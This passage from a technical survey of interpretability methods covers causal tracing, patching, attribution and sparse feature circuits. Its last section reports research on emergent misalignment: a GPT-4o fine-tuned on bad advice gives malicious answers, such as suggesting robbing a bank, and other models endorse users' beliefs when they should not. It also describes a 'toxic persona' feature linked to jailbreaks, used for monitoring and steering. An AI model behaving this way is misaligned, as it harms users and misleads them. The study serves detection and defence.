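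These figures overstate the case a little, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so within most layers there was hardly any variation for tracing to predict. A good part of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits in layer 28. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they measured success on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects, when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset, and when they replaced tracing with zero ablation.

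They also tried to make the two tasks more alike. Instead of inserting a false fact, they edited the model to erase a true one, to strengthen it, or to give the answer it had produced for the noisy prompt. In a fourth variant, fact forcing, they trained the model to give the true answer when the subject was noisy, which is nearly what tracing does by restoring a state. They tested each variant with four editing methods. Layer choice now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving more to predict than before, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing, where tracing added about 3 points.

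### Where information is carried and where to change it

Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing address different questions, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing finds where a model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing requires knowing which weights to change so that the model produces another answer.

Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer had no part in producing it. Suppose the score of "Seattle" minus the score of "Paris" is the sum of what each layer adds, and that layer 4 adds 3 while the others add nothing. Tracing would correctly pick out layer 4, but an edit that makes layer 8 add −5 would change the answer to "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in GPT-J, where one edited layer overrides what many others have accumulated. They still find this puzzling, because later layers depend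 on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers generally damages the model.

If this reply is right, it answers the objection to causal tracing, but it also means that successful edits are not the evidence for tracing that they seemed to be. Many layers can control the answer, and a successful edit shows only that the edited layer is one of them.

The two teams' results are also compatible, since middle layers may be the best place to edit on average even if tracing a single fact doesn't show where to edit that fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares layers rather than facts, in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because editing in Dream kept working in later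 layers after the tracing effects had declined. Gradient-based attribution and MLP knockout agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a flaw specific to tracing is unlikely to explain Dream's result.

The trace of a single fact may not be stable either. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but someone choosing one layer to edit would get a different answer for each wording. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead, and reports better editing results than earlier methods that use causal tracing, which often disturbed similar but unrelated facts.

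### Noise, metrics and windows

Tracing results also depend on choices unrelated to editing, such as how the subject is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with 145 pairs of facts. They compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with another of the same kind, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. MLP effects had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

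Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly breaks the model. They looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which John hands something to Mary. On ordinary prompts, the heads that normally supply the right name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers swapped the names, these heads behaved normally and attended to the new right name. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. They then restored the earlier heads that direct the attention of these heads. After a name swap, this fully restored the model's preference for the right name, but after noise it restored only about half of it.

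Part of what a trace with noise measures may therefore be the repair of damage that ordinary text never causes. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where a suitable substitute exists, but they do not call the noise results false. Replacement can also produce the sharper peak, as it did on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

The results also depend on the metric. Meng and colleagues measured probability. An alternative is the logit difference, which is the gap between the right answer and a wrong one in the scores (logits) that the model converts to probabilities. When Zhang and Nanda replaced subjects, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens in probability, but 1.22 times in logit difference. The special role of the last subject token, one of the original study's main findings, looks much weaker when measured by logit difference.

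Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the name task, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 after corruption, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to oppose the right name scored −0.022, just short of the detection threshold of −0.027. Logit difference has no such floor and detected the head.

Finally, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together to measure the effect of MLPs. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. A peak at layer 15 in a plot of joint restoration therefore reflects the combined effect of a group of layers, and layer 15 may have little effect by itself.

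### Repair after an ablation

Causal tracing restores an activation in a corrupted run, while ablation removes one from a normal run, where the rest of the network can compensate for the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. *The Hydra Effect* measured this compensation across a whole model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, on 1,209 factual prompts.

The researchers first converted each layer's output directly into token scores, which gives the layer's direct effect on the predicted answer. They then ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts, and recomputed the direct effects of all later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Many late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less.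 In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

An ablation can thus make an important layer look unimportant. It also distorts rankings, because later layers compensate more when the ablated layer has a larger direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect on a prompt explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training and had been proposed as the reason models learn to repair themselves.

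*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies four instruction-tuned models and GPT-2 small, questions whether "repair" is the right word. According to the paper, later components already oppose the earlier one in the intact model, by a fixed proportion of its output, and deleting the earlier component removes this opposition. The late MLPs in *The Hydra Effect* fit this description well. On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses of the same intervention. Zero and mean ablation change a component by an amount that depends on the prompt, while resampling changes it by an amount that depends on the prompt supplying the new value.

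One can also measure compensation head by head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablates a set of heads $S$, then repeats the ablation with another head $u$ frozen so that it can't respond:

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

Here $m$ is performance on the task. If freezing $u$ makes performance worse, then $u$ was compensating.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

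An intervention can also make a component look more important than it is. In the three-coordinate example given earlier, a patch changes the output through a normally inactive coordinate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give this example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found the same effect in GPT-2 small.

Makelov and colleagues returned to the task with John and Mary. The model has to keep track of which name came first, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. They used distributed alignment search, which finds directions by optimisation, to search that MLP for a direction along which patching would make the model choose the wrong name. The MLP has 3,072 inner neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its inner activation cannot affect its output. They removed the part of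 the direction that lay in those dimensions and patched again.

They did the same for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, but here they removed the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads don't read, because the later layers together read every part of the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. When the reduction is above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

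| What the researchers patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its invisible part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes every test. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part of the activation that the model never uses, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

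They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the invisible part of the direction. They also showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to such a patch. This gives a reason for the result of Hase and colleagues, because an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP, whether or not that MLP had anything to do with the fact.

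In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". Activations vary in many directions as the input changes, and the next layer need not read all of them, so even a faithful direction may have an invisible part. They illustrate this with a version of the three-coordinate example in which an input $x$ becomes $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. Patching the third coordinate from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, as it should. By their calculation, removing the invisible part gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

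That calculation depends on the length of the direction used in the patch. Wu and colleagues use the visible part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, without rescaling it, so it is shorter than the original direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. The patch then changes $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, and the output is 5. But with rescaling, the misleading direction passes the test too, because this network's output depends on only one direction and any patch along it transfers the whole difference. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is sound, and the argument has to rest on the evidence from GPT-2.

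Wu and colleagues find that evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial if the difference was small to begin with. But the average difference here was about 3.5, which makes the right name some 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce that to between 6 and 7 times. Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the factual experiment. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each one may do no more than produce one particular answer. When Wu and colleagues reran the name task, they got similar numbers, with answers changing in about 70% of cases for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. Both teams would look for the name's position in the residual stream. They disagree mostly about what a small effect in the MLP means.

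Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state in advance the assumptions that such claims need, including that a patch does not activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they read closely had a section on these assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but their coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would not usually show whether a paper has such a section.

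### Tracing facts through speech

Researchers continue to use causal tracing on new kinds of model. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied it to SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of text and speech. They used a speech synthesiser to read out the prompts from Meng and colleagues' study, located the subject in each recording, and added noise to the corresponding speech tokens. The model always answered in text.

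Written prompts gave almost the same traces as in the original text model, with strong effects at the subject, while spoken prompts gave far weaker and more spread-out effects that were still detectable around the subject. Modica and colleagues infer that speech only partly engages the recall mechanism that the model learned from text, but they also mention noise and an imperfect match between speech and text tokens as possible explanations. The method may also contribute. A spoken name can take up many more tokens than a written one, so restoring a single state may bring back less of it, which would weaken the trace even if the model recalled the fact in the same way. Replacing the spoken subject with another, as Zhang and Nanda recommend for text, would at least show how much of the difference comes from the noise.

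## Subject–verb agreement traced through sparse features

Causal tracing needs a separate run for every internal state it restores. This is practical for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and so only 384 states to test on an eight-token prompt. SAE features are far more numerous, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) worked with more than a million of them in one model. It used gradients to estimate every feature's indirect effect at once, kept the features with the largest estimates, and used ablation to test how much of the behaviour those features explain. Its main test case was subject–verb agreement.

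### Singular and plural subjects

Each example is a pair of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For this pair the metric is

$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

which rises as the model shifts towards the plural verb. The examples cover four sentence structures.

| Structure | Example | Verbs compared |
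|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

In the last two structures, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would sometimes choose the wrong verb form.

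Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a small research model with six layers, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. Both have separate dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer, and Pythia has one more for its token vectors. The dictionaries contain about 620,000 features for Pythia and 1.3 million for Gemma. About 1,900 of Pythia's features are active on an average token. Features that are off in both prompts can be skipped because they can't have an effect, but patching the rest one at a time would still take more than 11,000 runs for a single pair of six-token prompts.

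### Attribution patching

Call one sentence of the pair clean and the other patch. A feature's indirect effect is the result of the installation test from the pronoun study, measured here as a plain difference instead of a ratio:

$$\text{IE} = m(f_{\text{patch}}) - m(f_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{patch}}$ are the feature's values in the two sentences, and $m(f)$ is the metric on the clean sentence as a function of this one value. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

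$$m(f_{\text{patch}}) = m(f_{\text{clean}}) + m'(f_{\text{clean}})\,(f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}m''(f_{\text{clean}})\,(f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}})^2 + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps only the linear term:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = m'(f_{\text{clean}})\,(f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}})$$

The derivative $m'$ is the feature's gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with the feature's value. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradients of all features in one backward pass. Computing all the estimates therefore takes two ordinary runs, which supply the feature values, and one backward pass.

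The second factor in the estimate is the activation difference, which contrastive selection uses to rank features. Attribution multiplies it by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the feature. In the toy model with output $2A + 0B + 1C$, the gradients are 2, 0 and 1, and going from refused to answered requests changes features A, B and C by −1, −5 and 0. The attributions are therefore −2, 0 and 0. Feature B, which ranked first by activation difference, has an attribution of zero. These estimates are exact because the toy model is linear.

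Real models are nonlinear, and the estimate can be badly wrong where the output no longer changes much with a feature. Suppose the metric depends on a feature as $m(f) = 1 - e^{-5f}$, a curve from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that rises steeply from zero and then flattens. The table compares three swaps on this curve.

| Change in the feature | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Integrated gradients, 100 steps |
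|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.993 | −0.034 | −1.262 | −1.018 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.993 | 5.000 | 0.766 | 0.969 |

Attribution patching overestimates the effect of the small change by only 5%. For the change from 1 to 0, it takes the gradient at the starting point, where the curve is nearly flat and the gradient is $5e^{-5}$, or 0.034. Because of this problem, called saturation, it gives the feature almost no importance, although removing the feature would lower the metric by nearly 1. For the change from 0 to 1, it takes the gradient where the curve is steepest, and its estimate is five times too large.

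Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = (f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N} f_{\text{clean}} + \big(1 - \tfrac{k}{N}\big) f_{\text{patch}}\right)$$

As $N$ grows, the sum approaches the integral of the gradient along the path, which is exactly $m(f_{\text{patch}}) - m(f_{\text{clean}})$. Marks and colleagues used ten steps. In the example, this leaves errors of 23% to 27% on the large swaps, but the estimate is no longer wrong by a factor of 29. The errors remain because ten points are few for such a steep curve and the sum includes the patch value but not the clean one. This method also takes more computation. Features in different layers need separate passes, because changing one would change the other, so the computation grows with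 the number of steps and the depth of the model.

### How close the estimates come

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching, feature by feature, on 30 sentences with a relative clause. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much better there, so they used it for their circuits. They show the agreement in scatter plots but report no correlation, so it is hard to say how often the estimates would rank features differently from exact patching.

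Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the average error in estimated effects for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. When GPT-2 completed the sentences about John and Mary, the error was 18.1% for attribution patching and 3.3% for integrated gradients. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the errors were 51.7% and 40.6%. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names by a factor of 4.4, so it ranked the head 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th.

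The remaining error in Gemma is odd, because integrated gradients for a single head should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Zhang and Wang's own method, which also accounts for the curvature at five points along the path, left almost the same error, 40.7%, so most of it may have a cause other than curvature.

Their method adds back the second-order term that attribution patching drops. They recommend checking any component where the ratio of this term's size to the first-order estimate is above 0.3. In the saturated swap from 1 to 0 the ratio is 2.5, so the warning would work. But a single correction would only move the estimate from −0.034 to −0.118, and the method would need several steps to get close to the true effect. On models with 8 billion parameters or more, one correction per head took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while Zhang and Wang put integrated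 gradients at about 25 GPU-days.

Another approach, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), learns the pattern of errors from a small number of exact patches. The paper adds that accurately estimating each component's effect does not guarantee that a circuit made of those components reproduces the behaviour. Components can compensate for or depend on one another, as GPT-2's heads do, so the circuit needs its own test.

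### From scores to a circuit

A circuit here is a graph whose nodes are the parts of the model that matter for a behaviour and whose edges show which nodes influence which others. Marks and colleagues built theirs in three steps.

1. They rewrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the reconstruction missed. The missing part became a single **error node**, so that the rewritten model still computed exactly what the original did.
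2. They averaged each node's estimated effect over the sentence pairs and kept the nodes whose average was larger in absolute value than a node threshold. The same feature at two token positions counted as two nodes.
3. They estimated the effect of each edge and kept those above an edge threshold.

For an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, the estimate is a product of three factors:

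$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\right|_{\text{direct}}\cdot\,(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

The first factor is how strongly the metric responds to $d$, the second is how strongly $d$ responds to $u$ when every node between them stays fixed, and the third is how much $u$ differs between the two sentences.

To test a circuit $C$, the researchers ran the model with every node outside it set to its average value. **Faithfulness** is the share of the model's performance that survives:

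$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average metric for the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ is the average when every node is set to its average value. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75. **Completeness** is the same formula applied to everything outside the circuit, so a good circuit has a completeness near 0.

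Faithfulness and completeness detect different failures. If either of two features is enough to produce the right verb, a circuit containing only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1. The rest of the model can too, and completeness then shows that the circuit is missing something. Neither measure would detect the absence of a feature like C in the toy example, because setting it to its average changes nothing. These circuits describe how a model distinguishes singular from plural, but leave out whatever it needs to produce a verb at all.

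### Features against neurons

Marks and colleagues also built circuits from neurons in the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. They varied the node threshold and tested each circuit on sentence pairs they had not used to find it. The table shows rough sizes, averaged over the four structures.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features that explain most of the performance | 100 | 500 |
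| Neurons that explain half of it | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Features whose ablation removes the ability | a few | a few |
| Neurons whose ablation removes the ability | hundreds | thousands |

Two choices favour the feature circuits. One is that the first third of every circuit, including the neuron circuits, was exempt from the test, because early layers handle particular words and the test sentences used different ones. The other is that only feature circuits include error nodes. Each error node is a whole vector of hundreds of numbers, so counting it the same as one neuron is unfair, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Without error nodes in the residual stream, the feature circuits did much worse and could not reach full performance at any size. Leaving out only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. The dictionaries for Pythia capture between 83% and 99% of the variance in the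 activations, and evidently some of the remainder matters for agreement. The completeness result is less open to this objection, since ablating a few features removed the model's ability even when every error node stayed in place.

The researchers labelled every feature in two small circuits for agreement across a relative clause, one with 86 nodes in Pythia and one with 223 in Gemma. In both models, early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Some of these lead directly to features that promote the matching verb form. Others work with features that detect the start or end of the clause, and attention carries the subject's number to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase's main noun. If that noun is plural, such a feature stays active until the end of the phrase, except on any singular phrase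 inside it. In each model, more than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase.

Both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, because the researchers kept them small enough to label by hand. The labelled features therefore explain about a fifth of the performance, and different mechanisms could produce the rest. The Pythia circuit is also far less faithful than the average for circuits of about 100 nodes. Either relative clauses need more nodes than the other structures, or faithfulness rises steeply at around this size. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later retested the labelled agreement features on new nouns and found that the results depend on how one writes the feature values into the model.

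Researchers can apply the method without choosing a behaviour in advance. Marks and colleagues also took tokens that Pythia predicts well, grouped them by similarities in the model's internal state, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group contained sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3", where the next number is 4. Its circuit combined features that count upwards in general with features that detect one particular repeated pattern, so at least two mechanisms produced what looked like one behaviour. The researchers say that evaluating these automatically computed circuits is an open problem.

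### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In the most practical test of the method, Marks and colleagues tried to repair a biased classifier. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, to train a linear classifier on each model's activations to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

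The repair method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), first finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. Biographies don't come in matched pairs, so the researchers estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. They then read examples of text that activate each feature and judged whether the feature was relevant to profession. For instance, they rejected a feature that activates on female-related words in women's biographies and kept one that activates on "RN" and "nurse". They rejected 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's, and set these to zero. An optional last step is to retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

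The table gives percentages on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the prediction matched the person's gender, with 50% meaning no connection. The worst-group columns give the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
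| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
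| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matches a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. The classifier didn't learn to rely on gender again during retraining, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the data. The concept bottleneck classifies each biography by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". In Gemma, it comes fairly close and beats the version of SHIFT without retraining. Someone has to list words for the intended task to use the concept bottleneck, or read the features to use SHIFT.

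In the training data, a feature for women and a feature for nursing have about the same correlation with the label, so no ranking by association with that label could separate them. Attribution couldn't either. It gave causal evidence of which features the classifier depended on, narrowing more than half a million down to a few dozen, and people then read through those to decide which ones the classifier should use.

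The experiment doesn't show that attribution was the only way to find these features, because none of the baselines picked features by activation difference and then had people sort them. The next case, on misalignment after fine-tuning, compares the two rankings. The random ablations are also a weak control, since most randomly chosen SAE features are inactive on any given text.

Zero ablation also caused a problem in Gemma. Some features are active mainly on the marker that opens every text, and they can have large estimated effects although they carry no obvious information about the text. Feature C in the toy example behaves the same way. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret such features, so they didn't label or ablate them.

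They also abandoned a version of SHIFT with neurons, since hardly any neurons were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose the neurons most responsible for gender predictions, ablating them helped only modestly in Pythia and made Gemma worse. They explain that these neurons also carried information about profession.

### Circuits made of neurons

That poor result for neurons may depend on which coordinates are counted as neurons. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used those of the inner activation, before the second weight matrix. There is more reason to expect single inner coordinates to be meaningful, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating the inner activation would change what that function does, whereas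 the output space, like the residual stream, could be rotated without changing the model.

The researchers repeated the agreement experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Circuits of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than similarly scoring circuits of output coordinates. Most of the gap between neurons and features therefore came from the choice of output coordinates. Inner neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when the researchers ranked both with integrated gradients.

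A different attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as linear for the current input, for instance by holding attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, and then computes gradients in one backward pass instead of ten. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, out of some 459,000 at each token position. Arora and colleagues used the linear version of the model only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits by ablation in the original model, so an inaccurate ranking could have made the circuits larger but couldn't have inflated their scores. Results for Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in the earlier study, were broadly similar.

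Because inner neurons are part of the model, they also need no separate training and leave no reconstruction error, so a circuit made of them has no error nodes. But a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. Human raters gave the features in Pythia's agreement circuit an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, and the neurons 30. The neurons they rated were not inner MLP neurons, however, so that score doesn't show how interpretable inner neurons are.

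Arora and colleagues offer some evidence on this. They studied how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they used automatically written descriptions to pick 23 that fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's first choice of answer, the exception being the group for the concept of a state. However, the researchers multiplied the neurons' values by factors as extreme as −4 and 4, which may take them outside their natural range. They also chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so the other 234 may be harder to interpret. They acknowledge that the circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to understand easily. It remains unclear whether inner neurons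 would work for SHIFT, which depends on people interpreting every node.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an even smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Some of the neurons promote the correct verb and others oppose it. The circuit covers only how the model carries the subject's number to the position where it predicts the verb. It excludes the first MLP, which may compute that number, so the 18 neurons are not directly comparable with the 200 in Llama.

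## Misalignment after fine-tuning: activation differences against attribution

A language model that learns to give bad advice on one subject can start giving malicious answers on many others. Betley and co-authors discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI then looked for the features behind it by ranking features, first by activation difference and later by attribution, and compared the two rankings.

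### From bad advice to a toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 questions with wrong answers, each set covering one subject such as health, law or car maintenance. They then gave the models 44 prompts designed to bring out misaligned answers. Another model graded the answers and counted them as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work, while the version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause this misalignment.

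To find the features responsible, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ranked the features by difference of means, comparing activations on the same evaluation prompts before and after fine-tuning, instead of activations on two sets of texts. They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, numbered the features by rank, and narrowed them down in three steps.

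1. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

The ten remaining features ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by increase in activation. The nine features with the largest increases were all eliminated, and six of the ten that remained were outside the top 100. The activation ranking supplied the candidates, but most of the selection was based on steering.

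Feature 10 had the strongest effect. In ordinary text it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

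Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but only partly in the one trained on bad legal advice.

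Wang and colleagues also steered the original model with this feature while it read the training data. This lowered the model's loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones. Fine-tuning could therefore have strengthened the feature because the feature makes bad advice easier to predict. On this account, the model learned the persona from ordinary text before fine-tuning, and strengthening it also brought out the rest of the persona's behaviour.

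The feature is also useful for monitoring, which needs only a reliable correlation. Its increase in activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones, although the researchers had chosen the feature using some of those same models. It also gave an early warning, rising when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the same steering test to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature with the largest fall is strongly active on the marker that opens every assistant reply. Steering it back up reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that were best at restoring alignment caused little misalignment when the researchers steered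 the original model against them. Testing only whether features can cause misalignment would have missed them.

### Attribution between two answers to one prompt

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out two problems with this approach. The features that change most need not cause the behaviour, so the initial selection can discard ones that do. The approach also requires two closely related models, only one of which shows the behaviour.

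Their alternative uses a single model and prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt, from a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected another 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers from a different model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

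For an answer $C$, let $L(C) = -\log P(C)$ be the model's loss, and let $g_t(C)$ be the gradient of this loss with respect to the activation $a_t$ at prompt token $t$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) = -\big(g_t(C)\cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts. This is attribution patching, as in the agreement study, with the average as the replacement value. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the researchers mean-ablated the feature at that token. They average the result over the prompt's tokens, subtract the corresponding score for the other answer, and average over the pairs.

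The model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt do not depend on the answer that follows. Both answers in a pair therefore have the same activation term, and the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = \big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big(g_t(C') - g_t(C)\big)\cdot d_i$$

If $C$ is the misaligned answer and $C'$ the aligned one, the gradient term is the rate at which $\log P(C) - \log P(C')$ rises as the activation moves along the feature's direction. The table shows this calculation for four made-up features at one token.

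| Feature | Value minus average | Loss gradient, misaligned answer | Loss gradient, aligned answer | Attribution, misaligned | Attribution, aligned | Difference |
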